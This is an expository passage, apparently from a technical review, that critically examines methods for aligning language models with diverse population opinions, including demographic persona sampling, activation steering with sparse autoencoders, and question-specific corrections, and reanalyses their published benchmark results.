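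The printed example for Belgium, on Germany's influence in the European Union, shows the limits of what the statistics can guarantee. It uses only two age bands, 15 to 64 and 65 or over, and 29 combinations of age, gender, education and religion remain after filtering. These include Muslims of working age without higher education, but no Muslims with higher education and none aged 65 or over. Multiplying the published shares would give all these missing groups a positive weight, so the language model must have filtered them out as implausible. Wu and colleagues warn that this filter can exclude real minorities, and it appears to have done so here.

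### Results and ablations

Wu and colleagues tested four open models on 28,763 question-country pairs from GlobalOpinionQA. They also tested versions of the method with one part removed (ablations).

| | Mistral 7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question naming the country | 0.322 | 0.418 | 0.391 | 0.408 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.329 | 0.337 | 0.355 | 0.337 |
| Demographic Pluralism, population weights | 0.288 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.284 |
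| Demographic Pluralism, equal weights | 0.287 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.276 |
| – one opinion per group | 0.306 | 0.340 | 0.385 | 0.396 |
| – several opinions, no demographic groups | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.306 | 0.315 |
| – all attributes for every question | 0.289 | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.289 |

*Average Jensen-Shannon distance on GlobalOpinionQA (lower is better), from Wu and colleagues. The last three rows are ablations with equal weights.*

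With equal weights, Demographic Pluralism had distances of 0.267 to 0.287, compared with 0.329 to 0.355 for Modular Pluralism. These distances use natural logarithms, so their maximum is 0.83 rather than 1. Multiplying them by 1.2 makes them comparable with distances computed in base 2.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. Wu and colleagues ran a second comparison on a random 57 per cent of the questions to include methods trained on survey distributions. Demographic Pluralism and the direct question scored almost the same as before, but Modular Pluralism improved to between 0.305 and 0.316. This cut its deficit roughly in half on average, and to 0.013 for Mistral. A change in the questions should have affected the other methods' scores too, and Wu and colleagues do not explain the difference.

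In the ablations, dividing a country into about thirty groups and writing one opinion for each did hardly better than naming the country for the two Qwen models. Writing several opinions without any demographic groups did much better. It achieved 59 per cent of the full method's gain over the direct question for Mistral, and about 70 per cent for each of the other three models. Most of the improvement therefore comes from asking for different opinions, while the population statistics add a smaller but consistent amount.

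The pattern is different on VITAL, a subset of 1,676 cases about health and the environment. The most damaging ablation there used all the attributes for every question, which raised the distance for Qwen2.5 from 0.255 to 0.353. This is hard to reconcile with another of the paper's tests, where the same full set of attributes did far better than age and gender alone. Wu and colleagues caution that the two tests cover different cases. For Mistral on VITAL, one opinion per group worked better than several.

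Wu and colleagues also checked the predictions group by group. They used individual responses from the original surveys to reconstruct the real answers of 79 per cent of the groups. For Qwen2.5, the average distance between a group's predicted and real answers was 0.267, compared with 0.381 when each group had one opinion. So errors cancelling out between groups don't explain the whole improvement. The test doesn't measure whether each prediction is closer to its own group's answers than to those of other groups.

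### Why equal weights did better

Equal weights gave a lower distance than population weights for all four models, even though population weights are the obvious choice for estimating a country's opinion. The difference is small, between 0.002 and 0.008, but equal weights substantially change how much each group counts. In the Belgian example, they raise the share of people aged 65 or over from 24 to 45 per cent of the total, and that of Muslims from 2.5 to 14 per cent. The smallest group gets 220 times its population share.

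Wu and colleagues suggest that the model predicts large groups less accurately, and that population weights therefore give more influence to the worse predictions. Their evidence from GlobalOpinionQA is thin. The rank correlation between a group's weight and its error was −0.006 in high-resource countries, 0.010 in medium-resource ones and 0.059 in low-resource ones. With more than 900,000 groups, even a negligible correlation is statistically significant. On VITAL the correlations were somewhat stronger, from 0.065 to 0.137. The analysis also measures error as the distance from the whole country's answers rather than the group's own, so a group that differs from its compatriots counts as badly predicted.

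Wu and colleagues tried a third scheme, which favours small groups by giving each a weight in proportion to 1 − w(g). It did about as well as equal weights, but this is hardly independent support for equal weighting, because the two schemes are nearly the same. With 29 groups, the largest group gets 3.2 per cent of the weight under the third scheme and 3.4 per cent under equal weights. Wu and colleagues don't recommend equal weighting as a general rule, and a developer who adopted it would have to explain why a few thousand people should count as much as a million.

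### How much of the gain is flattening

A method that only spread its predictions more evenly would also have improved on concentrated ones. A uniform baseline would check for this and would have been easy to add, but neither Feng and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report one. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) list it first among their baselines for the same dataset in *Group Preference Optimization*, which trains a small extra network on groups' survey answers.

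Individual questions suggest that a uniform answer, which gives every option the same share, would be a strong baseline. Wu and colleagues print one case in full, a question to Pakistanis about putting the environment before economic growth. The real shares were 0.30, 0.30, 0.23 and 0.16. Asking the model directly gave a distance of 0.169 from these shares, Modular Pluralism 0.177 and Demographic Pluralism 0.019. The uniform answer would have scored about 0.09, far better than the direct question and Modular Pluralism but well short of Demographic Pluralism. On the Pew question about education spending, where opinion is less evenly spread, the uniform answer's distance would be 0.31, still lower than Modular Pluralism's average for every model.

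Averaging can also reduce error without any better understanding of the population. The total variation between an average of several predictions and the true shares can never exceed the average of their separate total variations, because errors in opposite directions cancel. This holds even when the predictions vary for no good reason. In the Pakistani case, the average included a prediction that gave 44 per cent to "completely disagree", which the main model made after reading a community model's comment that ended by choosing "completely agree". It also included a prediction based on a comment that described its author as an AI language model with no country of origin.

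The prompt in Demographic Pluralism asks for distinct opinions within each group, so the opinions differ by design. For irreligious Belgian men with higher education, the model wrote one opinion that Germany has too much influence, one that it has the right amount and one that it has too little. Weighting these opinions equally pulls the group's answer distribution towards one third for each option, regardless of what Belgians think.

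The readout may have made the baselines look worse than necessary. Wu and colleagues report a temperature of 0.1, which would turn probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 into near-certainty about the leading answer. A single direct question would then amount to one vote, and averaging over 88 opinions would amount to counting 88 votes. Reading the direct question at a temperature of 1, or at one fitted as carefully as the one Meister and colleagues used for GPT-4, might narrow the gap. However, the setting may not have affected the readout, because the printed predictions include shares such as 0.33, 0.55, 0.07 and 0.04, which would be surprisingly even after such sharpening.

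However, Feng and colleagues found that adding six comments barely changed the entropy of the base model davinci-002 on OpinionQA, from 1.07 with the question alone to 1.06. If the same holds on GlobalOpinionQA, flattening can't explain that model's improvement from 0.360 to 0.274. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, entropy rose from 0.40 to 0.71, so flattening probably explains some of its gain.

Wu and colleagues separated the questions on which one answer had more than 60 per cent support, where spreading probability evenly should do the most harm. With Mistral, Demographic Pluralism still had the lowest distance on these questions, 0.32 compared with 0.35 for the direct question. It also put slightly more probability on the two most popular answers, 77 per cent compared with 74. On the more divided questions, it put 58 per cent there compared with 55, while a uniform answer to a four-option question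 would put 50. More variety does not always help, since the distance for Qwen2.5 rose from 0.268 to 0.279 when a larger model wrote more varied opinions. The method therefore does more than spread probability evenly, but a gain of three percentage points on the most popular answers is modest. Without the uniform baseline, we cannot tell how much of the remaining improvement reflects knowledge of the countries.

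## Steering a model by changing its internal activations

Pluralistic decoding needs fresh comments for every question, so Luo and colleagues also tried to turn a person's comments into a correction that a developer can reuse on new questions. Their method, activation steering, changes the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, without changing its weights.

### From comments to a vector

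A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list, computes an update and adds it:

h(l) = h(l−1) + update from layer l.

Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta that many steering studies use, has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers per token. After the last layer, the model rescales the list and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits. Since each layer only adds to the list, a developer can add something as well. The basic procedure has four steps:

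1. Put each of N sample questions to the model twice, once with the person's comment in the prompt and once without it.
2. Record the residual stream at one chosen layer both times, usually at the last token, and subtract the second list from the first.
3. Average the N differences. The result is the steering vector.
4. When the model answers a new question, add the vector at the same layer, multiplied by a number called the strength. The new prompt contains no comment.

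With x for a question, c for a comment and λ for the strength, this is

v = (1/N) Σ ( h(x(i), c(i)) − h(x(i)) ), and then h′(x) = h(x) + λv.

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers. If one comment moves it from (2, 1) to (3, 1) and another moves it from (0, 4) to (1, 6), the differences are (1, 0) and (1, 2), and the steering vector is their average, (1, 1). Adding this vector at a strength of 1 changes the residual stream for a new question from (5, 2) to (6, 3). Researchers call it a difference-in-means vector because the average of the differences equals the average final value minus the average starting value.

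The method needs little computation or storage. Fifty samples take a hundred passes through the model, and a vector of 4,096 numbers fits in about eight kilobytes. Adding the vector takes almost no time, whereas pluralistic decoding runs the model once per person for every token. Luo and colleagues suggest that developers could keep a database of vectors and retrieve the one that suits a task. But the method requires access to the model's activations in order to change them, so developers can't use it on models that a company offers only through its own service.

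### The sparse-autoencoder version

Luo and colleagues don't average the residual stream directly. A single number in it usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, so they first translate the list with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network in two parts. The encoder turns the residual stream into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. The decoder turns the features back into a residual stream. With f for the features, enc(h), training minimises

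L = ‖ dec(f) − h ‖² + μ Σ |f(j)|.

The reconstruction loss, on the left, penalises the SAE for losing information. The sparsity loss, on the right, penalises it for using many features at once, and μ sets the balance between them. The steering vector is then the average difference in features:

s = (1/N) Σ ( enc(h(x(i), c(i))) − enc(h(x(i))) ).

At inference, the software encodes the residual stream, adds the vector s and decodes the result. Researchers hope that features correspond to separate concepts, so that a vector can change one concept without changing the others.

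The decoder in an SAE is normally linear, however. If D is its matrix, decoding the steered features gives

dec(enc(h) + λs) = dec(enc(h)) + λDs.

Apart from reconstruction error, the SAE version thus also adds the same list of numbers, λDs, to the model's activations for every question. It may find a better direction than the plain version, but it has the same basic form. Luo and colleagues didn't test the plain version, so we can't tell from their results whether the SAE helps. The method also requires an SAE already trained for the model. They concede that training one from scratch arguably takes more resources than fine-tuning a small set of the model's weights, which steering is meant to avoid.

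### Choosing the layer, strength and samples

The choice of layer to steer matters because the residual stream holds different information at different depths. Most of the studies below steer near the middle of the model, but Luo and colleagues got their best GlobalOpinionQA results for Llama at the last two layers. No reliable rule exists for picking a layer in advance, so a developer has to try several on questions whose answers are known.

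The strength also has to be found by search, because a vector that is too weak changes nothing and one that is too strong makes the model produce nonsense. Trying five strengths at each of 32 layers means comparing 160 settings, and with only 50 annotated questions, the best-scoring setting will lead partly by luck. A fair test needs more annotated questions that weren't used to choose the setting, which is difficult when the whole budget is 50.

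The samples determine what the vector represents. Adding a comment to a prompt changes its viewpoint, but also its length, its style, and whether it contains an opinion at all. The average difference includes all of these changes. Pairs that differ only in viewpoint, such as the same question followed by two opposing answers, give a cleaner contrast, but somebody has to write them.

### One vector for every question

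The method is inherently limited because λv doesn't depend on the question. A person who wants shops closed on Sundays would agree that "shops should stay closed on Sundays" and disagree that "shops should be free to open on Sundays". If "agree" is option A for both statements, the correction should favour A for the first and disfavour it for the second.

In a middle layer, a single vector could still manage this. It might represent something like respect for the day of rest, which later layers would combine with the question and convert into the right letter. Near the last layer, little computation remains. If w(k) is the row of the output matrix for option letter k, and we ignore the final rescaling, adding the vector after the last layer changes that option's logit from z(k) to

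z(k) + λ w(k)·v.

The added term depends on the letter and is the same for every question. A late steering vector may therefore improve or worsen survey scores mainly by making some letters more likely. This is an inference from how the model works, and no experiment described here tests it directly.

Such a shift can bias the answers toward one option letter. Suppose the person's view happened to be option A in most of the sample questions, and the vector raises A's logit by 2. If the model originally gave three options equal probability on whether shops should be free to open, the probability of A ("agree") rises from 33 to 79 per cent, and that of C ("disagree"), which the person would choose, falls from 33 to 11 per cent.

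A steering vector can also flatten a model's answer probabilities. For example, a model with an extreme form of the A-bias described earlier might give A, B and C probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 on every question. A vector that lowers A's logit by 2.08 makes all three equally likely. On the invented Sunday poll, where the two groups together split 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375, this would reduce the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the poll's from 0.425 to 0.083, even though the vector contains no information about the poll's topic or the people in it.

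Swapping the options would show how much of steering's effect depends on an option's letter and how much on its meaning. Researchers could ask each question first with "agree" as A and then with "agree" as B, and measure the changes, d1 and d2, that steering makes to z(A) − z(B). The part of the effect that stays with the letter is (d1 + d2)/2, and the part that follows the meaning is (d1 − d2)/2. If d1 is 1.2 and d2 is 0.8, the letter accounts for 1.0 and the meaning for 0.2.

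Developers should shuffle the answers in the sample questions too, so that the bias towards particular letters tends to cancel when they average the differences. With 50 samples and one random order each, roughly a seventh of a typical pair's letter effect would remain. Using both orders for every sample removes most of the rest and needs no new annotations.

### When a vector fails or reverses

A steering vector that works on average can still push some answers the wrong way. Braun (2025) looked for the causes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a chatbot's behaviour and attitudes. One question, for instance, is whether the model would rather have 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week.

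For each behaviour, Braun built a vector from 250 questions. Each question appeared twice, once ending in the answer that shows the behaviour and once in the answer that doesn't. Braun added the vector at layer 13 of the chat version of Llama 2 7B, then tested it on 500 other questions. With y⁺ for the answer that shows the behaviour and y⁻ for the other, the effect on a question is

Δm = ( z′(y⁺) − z′(y⁻) ) − ( z(y⁺) − z(y⁻) ),

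where z′ is the logit after steering. When Δm is negative, the vector has made the intended answer less likely relative to its alternative, and the question counts as "anti-steerable".

Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. Braun measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. In the two-number example, the differences (1, 0) and (1, 2) have cosines of 0.71 and 0.95 with their average. If they were (1, 0) and (−1, 1) instead, the average would be (0, 0.5), because the comments' opposite effects on the first number would cancel out. That could easily happen with a person who agrees with one statement and disagrees with the next.

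The other predictor was how well the vector's direction separates activations that go with the behaviour from those that don't. If the two sets overlap heavily along that direction, moving an activation along it doesn't reliably shift it from one set to the other. Braun also built vectors from seven kinds of prompt. They pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one tended to be hard to steer with the others. Rewriting the prompts is therefore unlikely to make a behaviour steerable if the model doesn't represent it along a single direction.

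Braun builds on earlier tests by Tan and colleagues, who found that steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on a considerable share of questions. This was partly because models favoured particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", even when the training pairs were balanced between the letters. Steering vectors also generalised best where the model already showed the behaviour without steering, which is discouraging for representing groups whose views are far from the model's default.

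The cosine check is the most useful part of this work for a developer with few annotations. It needs only the samples used to build the vector, so it can identify a vector that won't work before the developer pays for test data.

### A vector that moved the whole electorate

In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) tried to make a model represent American voters of different races more fairly. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the race, gender, age, education, ideology and political interest of 5,141 voters from a 2020 election survey, and had it choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump for each one. The survey also recorded each person's actual vote.

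The steering vector is the main direction separating the model's activations for 100 White voters from those for 100 Black, Hispanic or Asian voters, taken at layer 16 of 32 and scaled to a length of 1. This direction was almost the same as the difference in means (a cosine of 0.95). Several steering strengths were then tried on 200 voters.

| Strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
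| Share choosing the Democrat | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

*Results from Qi and colleagues. Of the same 200 people, 58 per cent had reported voting for the Democrat.*

At a steering strength of 4, almost every simulated voter chose Biden. Qi and colleagues settled on 1, the largest strength tested that kept the overall vote share within ten percentage points of the unsteered model's. On the full sample, steering at this strength changed 367 votes, 315 towards the Democrat and 52 towards the Republican. The error in the overall vote share rose from 1.4 to 6.6 percentage points, while the model's accuracy on individual votes fell by only 0.6 points.

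The vector also failed at its intended purpose. The largest error for any racial group rose from 16.9 to 18.2 points, and the larger of the errors for men and women nearly doubled, from 5.2 to 10.1. The Democratic share rose in every group, including those where it was already too high.

Option letters can't explain this drift, because the model answered with a candidate's name and the researchers randomised the order of the names. The fixed vector caused it by giving every voter the same push. A prompt that asked the model to consider individual signals and community representation separately changed almost as many votes, 338, but 175 went one way and 163 the other, so the overall share barely changed. The prompt didn't significantly reduce the racial error either. This result comes from one vector in one model, and a contrast between White voters and everybody else is crude, but it shows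 that a vector taken from a difference between groups can shift all of them.

### Steering cultural values with scenario pairs

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) got better results by choosing pairs more carefully. It used two scales derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from "survival" values, which put security first, to self-expression values.

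A language model wrote everyday dilemmas based on ten survey questions. In one, the model under test must support or oppose a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. The researchers selected 600 dilemmas and used half to build and tune the vectors. For each dilemma in that half, they ran the model on the situation followed by each of the two opposing choices, then averaged the differences in activations across dilemmas. Both texts describe the same situation, so taking the difference removes much of what is unrelated to the choice. In the tests, the researchers randomly labeled the choices "A" and "B", so a general preference for one letter should largely average out. These results are therefore better evidence that a vector can encode a value than scores from questions with a fixed answer order.

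One study steered three small models, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, towards Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. The vectors moved the models in either direction along the scales, depending on the sign of the steering strength, but the effect levelled off at a strength of about 0.5 to 0.6. On average, combining a vector with a prompt describing the country brought each model closer to the survey positions than either did alone, though Llama moved least.

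The vectors didn't control the two scales separately. Dang and colleagues divided each vector's movement on the untargeted scale by its movement on the targeted one. This ratio was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen, so a vector meant to make a model more secular also moved it roughly three-quarters as far along the other scale. Adding a prompt reduced the ratio to 0.53 for Llama but only to 0.73 and 0.74 for the other two. They point out that the scales are also correlated among real countries, at 0.47. Still, vectors that move a model along both scales at once make it hard to match a country that is secular and puts security first.

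The method needs data from a national survey, though only the averages on ten questions. This requirement is easy to underestimate because the vectors were built without human answers and contain nothing about any particular country. Information about the country came from the prompt and the steering strength, which the researchers chose to bring the model as close as possible to that country's real survey position. That position is a pair of averages, so a model could match it exactly without showing how much the country's people disagree. The comparison therefore tests steerable pluralism, not distributional pluralism.

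### Side effects and weaker steering

Adding a vector to the residual stream produces activations that later layers may never have received in training. Luo and colleagues got more nonsensical output from SAE steering than from pluralistic decoding. They suspect that the vector moves the model too far from what it has learned, since steering has no equivalent of the KL penalty that limits how far preference training changes a model.

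Dang and colleagues measured the cost on 1,000 questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Correct answers, per cent | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 58.5 | 73.4 | 60.8 |
| Country profile in the prompt | 59.8 | 71.9 | 56.2 |
| Steering vector | 56.1 | 70.7 | 56.4 |
| Vector and profile | 57.5 | 70.0 | 53.6 |

*Averages over the four target countries, from Dang and colleagues.*

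With 1,000 questions, a difference of a point or two could be noise, but Gemma's seven-point loss with the vector and the prompt together is too large to be noise. The vector alone lowered Gemma's score about as much as the prompt alone, so steering was no more harmful than asking the model to play a person from the country.

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* that a steering vector built from one narrow task can also worsen a model's behaviour in unrelated areas.

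Steering more weakly protects fluency. Braun cites work by Panickssery and colleagues in which strengths of 1 and −1 lowered scores on a general knowledge test by only a couple of percentage points, while large strengths visibly degraded the text. But reducing the strength scales down the whole vector, including the part the developer wanted. If five-sixths of a late vector's effect comes from the option letter, halving the strength leaves that proportion the same. In the voter study, the drift towards one party appeared even at the lowest strength tested.

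### Corrections that depend on the question

The other approach is to compute a new correction for each question. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compares such a method, DISCA, with a fixed steering vector for each country. DISCA changes the scores of the answer options rather than the model's activations.

The test was a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. Human answers from each country give six numbers between 0 and 1, one for each attribute, such as how often people spare the young over the old, humans over animals, or the larger group over the smaller. The error is the straight-line distance between the model's six numbers and the human ones.

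DISCA has the model answer each dilemma as four personas written from World Values Survey statistics, three for different age groups and one for the country as a whole. It presents the options in both orders and combines the results so that any preference for an option's letter cancels out. This precaution was needed because, in a three-country test, 27.6 per cent of decisions by Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, changed when the options were swapped. DISCA then moves the model's score towards the average of the four personas.

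How far to move depends, in principle, on how much the personas disagree. If Δ is the change that the country's real preference calls for, and N personas estimate it with independent errors of variance τ², the best fraction of the average correction to apply is

γ = Δ² / ( Δ² + τ²/N ).

With four personas, a needed change of 1 and a variance of 4, the best fraction is one half. The needed change, Δ, is unknown in practice, so as a substitute DISCA searches for a small refinement twice and shrinks it when the two searches disagree. Finally, it blends each score with a running average of its earlier scores for the same country.

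| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.454 |
| Country profile in the prompt | 0.452 |
| Fixed shift in the option scores, one per country | 0.439 |
| Steering vector, one per country | 0.430 |
| Random dropout, averaged over eight runs | 0.403 |
| Six persona prompts, averaged | 0.364 |
| DISCA | 0.346 |

*Average distance from human preferences for Phi-4 in 20 countries, with 310 dilemmas each (lower is better), from Dao-Sy and colleagues.*

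The steering vector removed about 5 per cent of the error, while DISCA removed 24 per cent. Dao-Sy and colleagues derived the vector by contrasting prompts such as "Answer as someone from" a country with a certain value with prompts for the opposite values. They added it at one layer with one strength, and acknowledge that a better search might improve it.

A more damaging finding for the country vectors is that they did worse than random dropout, which switches off a tenth of the model's internal signals at random and averages the results. Dropout contains no information about any country, but it makes the model less certain. The measure rewards less extreme answers, much as the distances in the survey studies do.

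DISCA's success is also weaker evidence for question-by-question correction than it seems. The running average, which pools all six attributes, has no weight for the first 50 dilemmas but makes up 93 per cent of the final score by the last one. Much of the gain comes from this component, which is nearly the same for every question. The persona average combined with the running average did at least as well as the full method on six of the seven models tested, and leaving out the refinement slightly reduced the error on all seven.

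DISCA did not depend much on having the right country's profile, either. Replacing it with the profile of a random other country raised the error from 0.356 to 0.357 for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and from 0.395 to 0.412 for one with 14 billion.

DISCA's results on survey questions were mixed. For 969 GlobalOpinionQA questions in 15 countries, it reduced the Jensen-Shannon distance from 0.367 to 0.319 with the smaller Qwen model, while simply averaging the persona predictions reduced it only to 0.359. However, DISCA also used a running average in this test, and the simple method did not. On a separate set of 560 questions with several options, where neither method used a running average, the simple method came closer to the real answers than DISCA did.

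The correction from a persona prompt depends on the question, because the model processes the description and the question together. In the table, six of them closed most of the gap between no correction and DISCA, without access to activations. But they were sensitive to wording. With one-sentence descriptions instead of long ones, the error was 0.460, slightly worse than with no correction.

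## What the experiment with 50 annotated samples found

Luo and colleagues tested both pluralistic decoding and SAE steering in experiments published in 2025 in the Findings of EMNLP, a language-processing conference. They conclude that steering with only 50 annotated samples gives a "consistent improvement" over both asking the model directly and putting a few examples in the prompt. Their results support this for the survey distances but contradict it for hate speech. On the third task, misinformation, every method scored so low that the differences between them mean little.

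### Two models and three tasks

Luo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They chose the base versions because *Modular Pluralism* had found that base models adapted best to several perspectives. Other researchers had already released SAEs for both models.

The survey task used 5,752 question-country pairs from GlobalOpinionQA, 200 of which were set aside for building steering vectors. Every prompt named the country. The comments came from community models in the "mixed" setting of *Modular Pluralism*, which adds models trained on descriptions of each continent's culture to those trained on political news and Reddit. With GPT-3.5, the mixed setting had lowered the average distance from 0.316 to 0.300.

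The hate speech task uses a dataset from *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues, 2023). Ten law students judged whether online posts broke any of eleven rules: two sections of Canada's Criminal Code, four provincial or territorial human rights codes and the policies of five social media platforms. Only 22 of the first 488 posts broke a rule, so the students rewrote harmless posts into hateful ones to get more violations. The researchers added about 1,500 posts very unlike any known violation. The test set has 709 posts, and the recall figures that Luo and colleagues published in 2025 imply that 55 are violations.

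The third task comes from *Misinformation with Legal Consequences (MisLC)* (Luo, Shayanfar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven law students read 711 tweets about the war between Russia and Ukraine and decided which ones made false claims that could have legal consequences, for instance under defamation or election law. Three students judged each tweet, and the majority decision was yes for 93 tweets, no for 540 and unclear for 78. The students often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.441, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for reliable data.

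Only the survey task measures pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani list the work under distributional pluralism, with countries as the human reference. In the legal datasets, each post has one correct label, so a method does not improve its score by representing a student who was outvoted on that label. Luo and colleagues claim in the conference proceedings abstract better alignment to values "from different demographics", but the only populations they tested were countries.

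### The settings and the scores

They compared five ways of getting an answer:

1. Zero-shot: the model answers with no comments in the prompt.
2. Few-shot: the prompt also contains three random examples from the tuning samples, with one annotator's view of each.
3. Full feedback: the model reads comments on the test question itself, one perspective at a time, and pluralistic decoding merges the predictions.
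4. Steering: the model answers once with each annotator's vector, built from 50 samples, and the software averages the predictions.
5. Steering with pluralistic decoding in place of the average.

| | Survey distance | Most common answer | Hate speech | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, zero-shot | 0.345 | 36.9 | 15.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama, few-shot | 0.347 | 12.8 | 33.0 | 7.4 |
| Llama, full feedback | 0.245 | 47.9 | 23.7 | 18.7 |
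| Llama, steering | 0.291 | 40.5 | 30.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama, steering and pluralistic decoding | 0.291 | 39.2 | 28.9 | 16.7 |
| Gemma, zero-shot | 0.414 | 27.9 | 36.8 | 12.6 |
| Gemma, few-shot | 0.290 | 1.2 | 46.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemma, full feedback | 0.239 | 46.2 | 77.7 | 18.9 |
| Gemma, steering | 0.289 | 42.4 | 21.4 | 17.8 |
| Gemma, steering and pluralistic decoding | 0.318 | 41.2 | 15.2 | 17.3 |

*Results from Luo and colleagues (2025). The first column is the Jensen-Shannon distance (lower is better). The second is the micro-F1 for the country's most common answer, which is roughly the percentage of questions the model gets right. The last two are F1 scores for the "yes" answer, out of 100 (higher is better).*

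The experiment compared steering with two baselines for two models on three tasks, using each task's main measure. Steering did better in nine of the twelve comparisons, though in one by only 0.001. The three losses were all on hate speech, where three examples in the prompt beat steering for both models, and Gemma did much better with neither examples nor steering (36.8) than with steering (21.4).

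The few-shot baseline was also weak by design. Luo and colleagues call it naive and say they expected it to perform poorly, so steering's losses to it are more serious than its wins, which are only modest evidence in its favor. When they gave Llama five examples instead of three, its hate speech score rose to 52.5, and with ten it reached 53.8, compared with 30.4 for steering. Those examples came from the same tuning samples, so they required no extra annotation. Misinformation scores remained poor with more examples, at 14.9 with five and 11.5 with ten.

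### The survey distances

Steering cut Llama's distance from 0.345 to 0.291 and Gemma's from 0.414 to 0.289. These reductions are the paper's best evidence for the method, but one of the baselines casts doubt on it. Gemma with three examples in the prompt had a distance of 0.290, almost the same as with steering, but its most likely answer matched the country's most common one only 1.2 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four options.

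Gemma probably scored so far below chance because it rarely gave an answer. Poor knowledge of public opinion can't explain a score that low. If the evaluation code finds no option labels among the ten most likely tokens, it presumably gives every option a value of zero, and the softmax turns these equal values into a uniform distribution. A model that failed to answer would then get the same distance as the uniform baseline.

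If that is what happened, giving every option the same probability results in a distance of about 0.29 on these questions, a baseline Luo and colleagues don't report. The steered models, at 0.291 and 0.289, would then be no better than this baseline, and only full feedback, at 0.245 and 0.239, would clearly beat it. Calculating the baseline would settle the matter and doesn't require running a model.

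Steering also made the models better at picking the most common answer, from 36.9 to 40.5 per cent for Llama and from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent for Gemma, so the steered models weren't just spreading their answers evenly over the options. But a preference for one option letter could produce scores like these. A model that gave the same letter every time and was right on 40.5 per cent of the questions would have an F1 of 2 × 0.405 / 1.405, or 0.58, for that letter and 0 for the others. Its macro-F1, the average over the letters, would be 14.4 per cent with four letters and 11.5 per cent with five. The steered models' macro-F1 scores were 13.6 per cent for Llama and 11.3 per cent for Gemma.

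With full feedback, the F1 scores were 27.2 and 26.4, far above what a model could get by always choosing the same letter, so these models must have been choosing different letters for different questions. The calculation assumes that Luo and colleagues computed F1 for each letter, and it is approximate because some questions have more than five options. Still, the result fits the earlier argument that a fixed vector near the end of the model, where steering worked best for Llama, mostly changes which option letter the model favors.

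### Hate speech and the fall in false positives

Luo and colleagues put more weight on precision than on F1 for the legal tasks, because content moderators care about how many harmless posts a system flags. They report that steering reduced Llama's false positives on both tasks.

The published figures for hate speech support them. Flagging every post would give an F1 of 14.4, so Llama's unaided score of 15.3 is barely better. At that score, fewer than one in ten of the posts Llama flagged were violations, unless it missed more than two-thirds of the violations. With most of the steering vectors, about one in five of the flagged posts were violations.

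| Rule behind the vector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal Code, advocating genocide | 22.1 | 54.5 | 31.4 | 136 |
| Human rights code, Alberta | 21.7 | 50.9 | 30.4 | 129 |
| Human rights code, Northwest Territories | 22.2 | 47.3 | 30.2 | 117 |
| Reddit policy | 21.2 | 52.7 | 30.2 | 137 |
| YouTube policy | 12.4 | 76.4 | 21.4 | 339 |

*Llama's hate speech results with each vector, from Luo and colleagues (2025). The last column is calculated from precision and recall, assuming 55 violations.*

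Despite this improvement, four in five flagged posts were still harmless. With steering, Gemma's F1 fell by 15 points. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that scores on the positive class remain low and that steering didn't improve the models' understanding of the task.

The table can also be used to test whether each vector carries its own rule. Advocating genocide is the most serious of the five offences, so a model that followed that rule should flag the fewest posts, as Luo and colleagues also predict. They find that the genocide vector gives the most "no" answers, and take this as a sign of some alignment. But it flagged about 136 posts, slightly more than either human rights vector, and only the YouTube vector's count differs clearly from the others. The genocide vector could give the most "no" answers without flagging the fewest posts because the model could also answer "unsure", and Luo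 and colleagues counted unusable answers as "unsure".

The F1 scores also don't measure how well a vector follows a particular rule. All the recall figures are multiples of 1/55, which means that the researchers scored every vector against the same 55 posts, whichever of the eleven rules those posts broke. A vector that perfectly followed the law on genocide would have missed most of them and scored badly. Nine of the eleven rules also describe very similar behaviour and differ mainly in the groups they protect, as Luo and colleagues noted in the 2023 study.

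Averaging the five vectors' predictions gave an F1 of 30.4, no better than using the genocide vector alone but higher than the 23.7 that Llama got with full feedback. If the vectors worked by conveying the content of the rules, putting the rules in the prompt should have worked at least as well. A simpler explanation is that the vectors mostly made Llama less likely to answer "yes". That helps a model that flags nearly everything, and it may explain why Gemma, which was already more selective, did not improve.

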